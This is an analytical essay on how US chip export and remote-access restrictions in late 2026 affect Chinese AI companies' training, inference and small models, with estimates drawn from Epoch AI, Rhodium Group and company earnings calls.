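For now, Chinese chipmakers can't meet demand. SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to a Maybank analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026) reports that Tencent is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. Such spending can eventually pay for new factories, but chipmakers already near full capacity have few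 extra chips to sell until then.

Newer processes would help if they produced more working chips, but Kumar and Sahu report that only about 20% of SMIC's 5-nanometer chips work. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that access to advanced manufacturing machines is the real constraint on Chinese AI chips. High-bandwidth memory is made in different factories, so improvements at SMIC won't by themselves make it plentiful.

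Software was another obstacle when Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025. Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, had a twelve-year head start on Huawei's, which developers described as unstable and badly documented. Huawei had to send engineers to its biggest customers to help them move their code. This obstacle seems to be shrinking fastest. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested Huawei's Ascend 950PR and called its software mature, partly because DeepSeek's engineers had been improving it. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. They also write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", a shortage that better software can't fix.

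### Better methods help companies with more chips

If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a company with 10,000 chips can do the work of 20,000, but a rival with 100,000 can do the work of 200,000 and is still ten times ahead. American companies can adopt DeepSeek's published methods while keeping many of their own secret. Different companies also develop similar ideas at about the same time. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, points out that the American company Thinking Machines Lab announced a looped model three days before Zhipu did.

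Rasser says efficient algorithms and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier", because a developer there needs both. Sanders expects China to remain a fast follower as long as the United States keeps its advantage in compute.

Larger developers may even gain more from the same method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. Even after including other studies' estimates for the innovations they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

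They then trained models of different sizes and found that much of the missing gain depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had an advantage over the older design it replaced that grew with compute. Including this effect let them explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain, most of it from the change to transformers. Many other innovations saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

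If a method's saving doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and it saves a factor of 8 in a run of 10^21 operations, it saves a factor of 64 in a run of 10^24. A developer that can afford only the smaller run gets much less from the same method. The finding weakens the assumption that efficiency helps poorer developers catch up, though it rests partly on extrapolation from small experiments, and the next important method may not behave like the transformer.

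Benchmark scores seem to contradict the claim that chips limit frontier development. Kumar and Sahu cite a Stanford estimate that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7% in March 2026, while the gap in chips grew. They take this as a sign that better hardware isn't producing better models. The gap may have narrowed partly because tests have a maximum score. If the relationship that Mertens and colleagues measured holds near the top of the scale, ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to about 95%. A constant tenfold advantage in compute would then look like a shrinking lead as scores rose. DeepSeek's position a few months behind the frontier is still impressive, but it is better evidence that the company is good at following the leading labs than that chips matter little.

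### Why inference moves first

Chinese chips are replacing Nvidia's much earlier in inference than in frontier training. In August 2026, Zhipu said that GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 300 billion parameters, ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026). The chip count is the company's own figure, but developers had already used the model under another name for more than 60 trillion tokens, which is evidence of heavy use. Blablová and Rahman found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

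One reason is that chip failures disrupt large training runs more than inference services. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. In a training run on 10,000 chips, one fails about every four and a half hours, and the whole run may have to stop and restart from a saved copy. A model copy serving users on 16 chips has a chip fail about once every four months, and other copies can take over its users. If Chinese chips fail more often than Nvidia's, an inference service has a few more interruptions, while a large training run may spend much of its time restarting.

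Inference also takes less programming work than training. It needs only the calculations that turn a question into an answer, and engineers can tune the code once for a model that will serve users for months. Training also needs the calculations that adjust the model's parameters, and researchers keep changing the code as they try new ideas. Each change can expose a new bug in unfamiliar software.

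Inference also depends more than pretraining on memory bandwidth, where Huawei's chips come closest to Nvidia's. Reinforcement learning rollouts share this dependence, so they may move to Chinese chips before pretraining does.

Wu said Alibaba would also give T-Head's best chips first to teams developing models at Alibaba and its closest partners, while it would buy more kinds of chips from other Chinese makers for inference.

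## What the November 2026 restrictions slowed

When the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, Chinese companies were renting nearly a third of their AI compute abroad. Suddenly losing that compute is the closest thing to a test of whether frontier development or small-model deployment suffers first. Tencent expects a delay to its next model but no effect on its cloud business, while Alibaba expects its services to grow more slowly too. These are forecasts, because data center operators have until February 2027 to get licenses for their existing Chinese customers.

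### How much compute was abroad

Kok and colleagues got the estimate of roughly 30% from an interview with Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm. They also cite the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which projected before the rule that the overseas capacity open to Chinese firms would grow from the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The extra 1.8 million would have been enough for a dozen clusters that could each train xAI's Grok 4 in 100 days.

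If 1 million H100 equivalents are 30% of the total, Chinese companies have about 3.3 million, including 2.3 million in China. ABC News reported that the institute thought the overseas share could be about a third by the end of 2027, which implies a total of 8.4 million, with 5.6 million in China. So even without foreign data centers, Chinese companies might end 2027 with more compute than they have now. The 5.6 million may be too high, since the projection dates from October, before Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China.

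The rule therefore mainly slows growth in total compute. On these rough figures, total compute would have grown 2.5-fold in 2027 with the foreign chips and will grow 1.7-fold without them. The compute used in frontier training runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

New capacity in Southeast Asia stopped almost at once. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four countries there, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks also became cautious. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, although nobody had reported a cancellation. That money would buy at most 260,000 H200s at $30,000 each, about a seventh of the growth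 the Institute for Progress had expected.

Chip rental prices also fell slightly. An hour on an Nvidia B300, a newer version of the B200, cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Asian data centers were sounding out American customers to replace the Chinese ones. The 7% drop fits a loss of Chinese demand, but it is small enough that it could have other causes.

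Smuggling may replace some of the lost compute. Nanos and colleagues point out that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of that gap reflects legal trade, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. But the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. If smuggling continues on that scale, the loss will be smaller than the 30% figure implies.

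### What Tencent, Alibaba and Moonshot expect

Tencent reported its quarterly results on November 18, two days after the government released the rule. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, said, "We actually don't see an impact," and explained that the cloud business mainly runs inference. He said Tencent could run inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese-made chips (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Martin Lau, the president, agreed that domestic chips should cover inference, particularly for Tencent's smaller, more efficient models.

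Lau was less optimistic about training. He expected the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's own model, to take longer. He said every Chinese company would have less advanced compute, no matter when it had started leasing or building capacity abroad.

Alibaba, which reported a day later, gave almost the opposite account. Chief executive Eddie Wu said the rule would affect next year's products and services. He suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45%, then recover to 50% or more by 2028. But he thought it was too early to say how the rule would affect Alibaba's Qwen models.

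Moonshot has made no public forecast. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that, in the worst case, where it loses all overseas computing, the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. Moonshot might still get some capacity under a license, or rent below the rule's limit.

In early December, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) cited four people who said the three companies were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips, and would move most of that budget if it lost access altogether. Alibaba had planned to spend even more overseas than Tencent. None of the three has decided how much to move, because they don't yet know how strictly Washington will enforce the rule.

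Chinese factories can't make enough chips for companies to spend all this money on. Three of the people expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. Wu has said that Alibaba may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity. If companies have the money and the customers but spend less because they can't get chips, chips are the binding constraint.

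However, Tencent may have other reasons to spend less. Its capital expenditure rose more than sixfold in the third quarter, to 81.4 billion yuan, and could hardly keep growing at that rate. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) attributes Tencent's weaker profits to its AI spending, although the company plans to keep investing in compute until 2028. The large purchases before the rule may also have made it easier for Mitchell to say that the cloud business would be fine.

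### How a 30% loss can double training time

A company that loses 30% of its chips can spread the loss evenly or protect its customers. If it spreads the loss evenly, every job takes about 1.4 times as long, so six months of training becomes less than nine. If it protects its customers, training slows down much more. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, loses 30,000, and takes them all from training and experiments:

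| Chips for training and experiments before | Chips left | Six months of work becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 50,000 | 9.6 months |
| 60,000 | 30,000 | 12 months |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 24 months |

The more of its chips a company already uses to serve customers, the longer the delay to its next model. Justin Lin, the former lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January that deliveries to customers took up most of the company's compute. If so, this would be a particular problem for Alibaba.

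Moonshot's forecast matches the middle row. It would also match a company that had half its chips abroad and spread the loss evenly. Moonshot may well depend on rented chips more than most companies do. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that startups such as Moonshot and MiniMax are the most vulnerable because they would have to rent computing from their rivals. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in their own data centers and hardware.

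The table assumes that chips set the pace for the whole six months. Engineers also need time to prepare data and test the model, and losing chips wouldn't lengthen all of that work, so the delays would be shorter than the table shows.

A company can also keep to its schedule by training a smaller model or running fewer experiments. In November, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which reworks an existing model. Its much larger GLM-5.5 was late, partly because American companies had made distillation harder. So a company might release models as often as before and still fall behind. Anyone measuring the rule's effect in 2027 would have to look at how much models improve as well as when they come out.

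### Slower growth in services

Tencent's statements suggest that training suffers and inference carries on. Alibaba's forecast complicates this, because Wu expected the rule to affect services.

The two companies may differ mainly in how fast they are growing. Revenue in the Tencent division that includes cloud computing and financial technology rose 9.4% over the past year, though the cloud part could have grown faster. Alibaba's AI and cloud revenue rose 53%. If computing needs grow in line with revenue, a business with 100,000 chips needs about 9,000 more in a year at Tencent's rate and 53,000 more at Alibaba's. Tencent could serve its existing customers and most of its new ones with the chips it already has, while Alibaba would have to turn away many new customers.

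Weak demand is unlikely to be holding Alibaba back. Jacob Cooke, of the Beijing consultancy WPIC Marketing + Technologies, told the Associated Press that Chinese businesses still had a lot of "untapped demand".

Alibaba's expected loss is still modest. Its AI and cloud business earned 61 billion yuan in the quarter. Another year of 53% growth would take that to about 93 billion, while growth of 30–45% would take it to between 79 and 88 billion. The difference is 5–15% of the revenue Alibaba would have earned, assuming it could have kept up its recent growth. Wu kept the company's target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue for 2030, so he expects a delay of a year or two and no lasting damage.

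Revenue may understate the effect, however, because Alibaba could raise its computing prices again, as it did earlier in 2026 when chips were scarce. If revenue grew 40% and prices rose 20%, customers would be using only about 17% more computing.

However, not all of the lost growth would come from inference. Cloud customers also rent chips to train or adapt their own models, and Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data center expansion abroad. When a cloud company has fewer chips to rent out, some of the slower growth it reports reflects training delays at other companies. According to Mitchell, Tencent's cloud business is mostly inference, which may be another reason the two forecasts differ.

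### How far to trust the forecasts

Executives rarely lie outright on earnings calls, but they do choose what to emphasize, so a statement that could hurt the share price is more convincing than one that could help it. Lau had no obvious reason to invent a delay to Hunyuan, nor did Wu to invent slower cloud growth. Mitchell, however, had a good reason to tell investors that the cloud business was safe. If we count only the admissions, the rule slows both training and the growth of services.

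There is reason to be more cautious about Wu's remarks on chips. According to Ganglani, Wu said that current T-Head chips could already support training very large models, without waiting until early 2027. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it benefits if investors think well of the chips.

He expected T-Head's production to ramp up in 2027 or 2028, and said Alibaba would then be better able to control how fast it updates its models. This suggests that Alibaba doesn't fully control that pace now, however good each T-Head chip may be.

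The reports about Moonshot and the companies' budgets come from anonymous sources, who may know the plans well but may also want to influence how Washington enforces the rule. A company hoping for a license might exaggerate the damage, while one that wants the controls to look pointless might play it down.

The test also favors the conclusion that training suffers first, because the rule exempts clusters of up to about 758 H100s and so mostly hurts work that needs larger ones.

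The chips that Chinese companies lost were also the ones they used most for training. AsiaOne describes renting abroad as a crucial workaround for developers who wanted to train cutting-edge models. Training can run anywhere with enough power and chips because no user is waiting for an answer, but a chatbot for users in China works better from a data center close to them. If Chinese companies had suddenly lost 30% of their chips at home instead, their customers would probably have noticed much sooner.

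Chinese companies could offset some of the slowdown by moving more of their domestic inference to Huawei accelerators, which would free Nvidia chips for training. Lau still expects a delay, because either Tencent has already moved most of the inference it can, or its remaining Nvidia chips in China are too few or too weak to replace the rented ones.

In early 2026, demand outgrew the companies' chips at home, and they rationed their services, so customers felt the shortage first. In November, the companies faced losing chips abroad, and the first forecasts were of delayed models. Which activity suffers first seems to depend on which chips run short, as well as on which activity needs more of them.

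The test largely leaves out inference on Chinese models when both the cloud provider and the customer are headquartered outside China. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Many of these models are open-weight, so an American cloud company can download one and run it for a German company. The rule covers computing for companies headquartered in China, so it doesn't apply in this case. The use of Chinese models abroad could keep growing even if their developers have no chips to serve anyone there, though the developers would earn much less from it.

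### Small models and the chips in devices

None of these companies has forecast any trouble with small models, and Lau mentioned them only as the easiest thing to run on Chinese chips. Investors ask about cloud revenue and flagship models, so this is weak evidence that small models are unaffected. The amount of compute left in China is better evidence.

If each chip performed 200 trillion useful operations per second, a 20-billion-parameter assistant could write 10,000 tokens a day for each of a billion people using about 1% of the 2.3 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies seem to have in China. Agents that processed a hundred times as many tokens would need all 2.3 million. So losing foreign chips hardly affects ordinary use of small models, but it could limit the use of agents in data centers if everyone came to rely on them heavily.

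The rule's limits on foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers may affect small models more directly. According to AsiaOne, TSMC has suspended some of these designers' advanced orders and is generally steering them toward its 28- and 40-nanometer processes. Chips made with the 28-nanometer process, which TSMC introduced in 2011, have far fewer transistors per unit area than modern phone processors.

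It is not clear which products the suspended orders were for. If they included processors for cars, robots or cameras, the rule has already slowed some hardware for small models. A Chinese robot maker could still buy a foreign module such as Nvidia's Jetson, so Chinese chip designers would lose more than the companies that use their chips.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030

The companies are forecasting a year or two ahead. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, estimates how the rule and other US policies could change the balance of compute by 2030. It compares all compute installed in the United States with all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

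In one scenario, President Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, but only through large American cloud companies. In the other, the government strictly enforces the limits on remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws the licenses for H200 sales. Each scenario has a version in which Chinese chipmakers expand production quickly and one in which they don't.

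| US policy | Chinese chip production | US advantage in 2027 | US advantage in 2030 | Chinese compute in 2030 as a share of US compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Weak growth | 7 times | 5 times | 20% |
| Transactional | Strong growth | 7 times | 3 times | 33% |
| Strict enforcement | Weak growth | 12 times | 17 times | 6% |
| Strict enforcement | Strong growth | 12 times | 5 times | 20% |

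Under strict enforcement, the gap doubles from 6 times to 12 times in 2027, so Chinese compute halves relative to American compute. This loss is bigger than the 30% rented abroad because the scenario also ends smuggling and H200 sales.

Rhodium Group calls domestic production the dominant variable toward the end of the strict scenario. In the last column, which converts the firm's rounded figures into shares, strong growth in Chinese chip production adds about 13 or 14 percentage points under either policy. That raises the Chinese total by two-thirds, from 20% to 33%, if foreign chips are still available, but more than triples it, from 6% to 20%, if they are not. Chinese factories don't have to produce more chips in the strict scenario to become decisive, because they are almost the only source left.

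US policy matters about as much on this measure. Moving from the transactional approach to strict enforcement lowers it by about 13 or 14 points, however much China produces. These comparisons are approximate because the original ratios are whole numbers and the amount of American compute may differ between scenarios.

Strong growth in Chinese chip production is far from certain. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 because export controls restrict its main ways of growing. Other Chinese chipmakers will add to the total, but many depend on the same crowded factories as Huawei.

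Lau predicted that export controls would speed up China's chip industry, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued the same. If they are right, and Chinese production grows strongly under strict enforcement but weakly under the transactional approach, the American advantage in 2030 is 5 times under either policy, on Rhodium Group's figures. If policy makes no difference to Chinese production, the advantage is larger under strict enforcement, at 17 times rather than 5 with weak Chinese growth, or 5 times rather than 3 with strong growth. So even if controls backfire, strict enforcement at worst gives the United States the same lead in 2030 as the transactional approach, after several years in which the American lead was larger.

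Even with a tie in compute, the two countries' positions would differ between the scenarios. In the strict scenario, China would own nearly all its compute and make most of its new chips. In the transactional scenario, China would rent much of its compute from American companies, and Washington could cut off that access again.

How much those earlier years matter depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think the United States has a limited time to use its compute lead before models can build their successors without human help. If they are right, a 12-fold lead in 2027 may matter more than a lead of any size in 2030. Huang and others see self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. On that view, a temporary lead matters less and may not justify the lost sales or the push that restrictions give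 Chinese chipmakers.

Rhodium Group expects worries about Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House to keep the US government from committing fully to either policy, while Beijing continues to build up its own chip industry. Chinese companies would then face years of uncertainty about whether they can rent chips abroad. That uncertainty hurts training more than most other AI work, because a developer has to secure a large cluster months in advance and keep it until the run is finished.

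## How far small models trail the frontier and depend on it

Language models that fit on a gaming graphics card match the benchmark scores of the best models roughly 6 to 12 months later. They need few chips to run, though the companies that made them usually needed a great many. Small models therefore still depend on advanced chips, but mainly to improve, because models that people have already downloaded keep working.

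### Two large training runs behind a small model

In January 2025, DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on answers from its reasoning model R1. One started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and fits easily on a gaming card at 4 bits per parameter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at about 4 × 10^24 operations and says that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distill it. On those figures, the whole chain takes this much compute:

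| Step | Operations | Time on one chip at 120 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 1,060 years |
| Training Qwen2.5-14B | 1.6 × 10^24 | 420 years |
| Distilling R1 into it with 4 billion tokens | 3.4 × 10^20 | 32 days |
| Adapting the result on 100 million tokens | 8.4 × 10^18 | 19 hours |

Having R1 write the 4 billion tokens takes about as many operations as the distillation, and both are tiny compared with the first two rows. Qwen2.5-14B took 40% as much training compute as R1 despite being smaller, because Alibaba trained it on nearly 20 trillion tokens. A company that downloads the finished model does only the last step, which is about 1/670,000 of the total.

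Some frontier developers make small models themselves, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Google and OpenAI have also published models that fit on a gaming graphics card.

### The lag on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far such models trail the frontier. It first calculated the largest model that fits on Nvidia's best gaming card, assuming 4-bit parameters and leaving room for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens and some overhead. The limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the newer RTX 5090. Epoch then fitted one trend line to the scores of the best open-weight models under the limit and another to the scores of the best models of any size, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

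| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two answers | 12.4 months |

A 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. The lag behind the frontier is longest when people judge the answers, which suggests that small models do better on tests than in use. In those human ratings, however, small models were improving faster than the frontier.

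Long reasoning reduces the size of the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090. If a model writes 20,000 tokens, its record of the conversation grows from about 7 gigabytes to 16, which lowers the limit from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

Epoch AI had not published a newer estimate for gaming cards by November 2026, but its other data allow a rough one. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026 that is under the RTX 5090's limit, scores 144.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led the index in March 2025, scores almost the same, 144.6, which implies a lag of 11 months. But the Qwen model's score is uncertain. It could be as high as GPT-5's, which would make the lag about 6 months, or lower than o1's, which would make it more than 14 months.

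### Open-weight models of any size

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than that, but most people can't run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 70 times too big to run on a gaming graphics card.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which no closed model was clearly better. This method counts a statistical tie as catching up. If the open model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the overall gap doesn't seem to be closing.

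Government testers have found similar lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills and found that GLM-5.2 trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) independently calculates a shorter lag for the same model from the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two more specialized results from the autumn.

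| Measured by | Subject | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

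### What a lag in months can hide

A model can be only a short time behind the frontier and still be much less capable if the frontier has just jumped. Frontier cyber skills jumped in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had ever recorded.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, the strongest closed models took full control an average of 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would have been smaller for ordinary customers.

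The choice of benchmark matters just as much for small models. Epoch AI compares R1 with the smaller Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on its answers:

| Model | Parameters | MATH | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Distilled 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Distilled 14B | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% | 69.7% |
| Distilled 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
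| Distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores almost as high as a teacher nearly 100 times its size on MATH, a set of competition problems, but about a third lower than the teacher on graduate-level science questions. The smallest model gets 34% on the science questions, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Developers of small and open models tend to tune them to well-known tests. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune them to, and that distilled models are often worse at recalling facts. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, especially when one user keeps bringing new kinds of problems. The frontier may also be further ahead than published scores suggest, because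 leading companies don't release all their best models.

All of this makes the true lag longer than the measured one. Still, a model half a year behind can do serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

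### Why followers stay behind

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better compute efficiency lets followers match an existing capability once it becomes cheap enough for them. Leaders apply the same improvements to larger budgets, so they reach new capabilities first.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. Frontier developers also increase the compute they use about fivefold each year. Together, these trends make a leader's effective compute grow roughly 30-fold a year.

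A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and the same growth rate would stay about eight months behind, because that is how long the leader's effective compute takes to grow tenfold. This is close to the measured lags, though followers also copy and distill, which should shorten their lag.

Suppose a chip shortage stops the follower's compute from growing for a year, while the leader's keeps growing. The leader ends the year with 50 times the follower's compute, and the lag grows from 8 months to about 14. The follower still improves during that year because its methods get better. A shortage like this lengthens the lag by about half a year for every year it lasts.

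### Why the gap might close anyway

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach a different conclusion. They start from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. For a well-designed training run with *C* operations, they use this formula:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × *C*^−0.155

No amount of compute can reduce the 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. More compute does shrink the rest, but halving it takes nearly 90 times as much.

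They then imagine a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year and a rival who starts at the same level but spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms give both of them 3.9 times as much effective compute per dollar each year. Their formula gives the following results:

| Years | Rival's spending as a multiple | $1,000 developer's loss above the floor | Rival's loss above the floor | Gap |
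|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years. It then shrinks, even though the rival's budget lead keeps growing, because the rival is already close to the floor and has little left to gain.

Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to close faster for people who only run models. If the cost of running a model falls tenfold, a user can afford a model ten times larger, and training a model of that size well takes about 100 times as much compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from the same research group at MIT, estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold each year. But closing the gap this way requires somebody to train the larger model and let others use or distill it, so users still depend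 on frontier developers.

In historical data, Gundlach and colleagues found that cheaper models were quickly catching up with more expensive ones, but the gap between small and large models was constant or growing.

The two arguments differ on whether the leading model's progress has a limit. Gundlach and colleagues assume that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of human text, so the leader eventually runs out of things to learn. Pilz, Heim and Brown assume there are always new capabilities worth reaching first. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data the models generate, which is how developers now train reasoning models.

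*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit. On measures without one, the gap generally persists unless the measure grows extremely slowly with compute.

The same two models can even converge on one measure and diverge on another. Consider a task made of many steps, all of which have to go right:

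| | Chance of an error per step | Success on one step | Steps completed with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model now | 4% | 96% | 17 |
| Frontier model now | 1% | 99% | 69 |
| Small model later | 0.2% | 99.8% | 346 |
| Frontier model later | 0.01% | 99.99% | 6,931 |

The gap between small and frontier models on single steps shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.2, while the gap in the length of task they can handle grows from 52 steps to nearly 6,600. The choice of model will therefore soon stop mattering for reading invoice numbers correctly, but it will matter more and more for a month of unsupervised software work.

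Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls restricting a rival's compute only delay the rival if a capability has a ceiling, but can preserve a lasting lead if it doesn't. Small models mostly do tasks with a ceiling, which is one reason to expect chip restrictions to matter less for them in the long run. Contests are an exception, because being good enough doesn't help against a better opponent. For example, a cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion but would still lose to a stronger chess engine.

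### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

Distillation can shorten the lag for developers with little compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation cuts the compute they need several-fold, though it calls the evidence patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because models also need to practice reasoning by trial and error. It expects much bigger compute savings for anyone who wants only a few narrow skills, as many users of small models do.

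Distillation is also cheap. OpenAI once charged $60 per million tokens for o1's answers, and at that price 4 billion tokens would cost $240,000. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens.

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic got better at stopping competitors from collecting answers this way. Moonshot has reportedly responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Safeguards at two companies therefore have limited effect if another company's model works nearly as well for distillation.

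The clearest reported delay is at Zhipu. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. Two people familiar with the matter said the model was late, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said new US restrictions on renting chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

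A single unnamed source is weak evidence for what caused the delay. GLM-5.5 could easily have run late for other reasons, since it has four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4. The account is plausible, though, because distillation saves compute. If distillation had cut Zhipu's compute needs to a third, losing it would be like losing two-thirds of the chips for that work. Restrictions on chips and on distillation therefore make each other more effective.

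Moonshot's next model may also be late. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) calculates that Kimi K4 would not arrive until mid-2027 if Moonshot lost all its computing capacity abroad. It also cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

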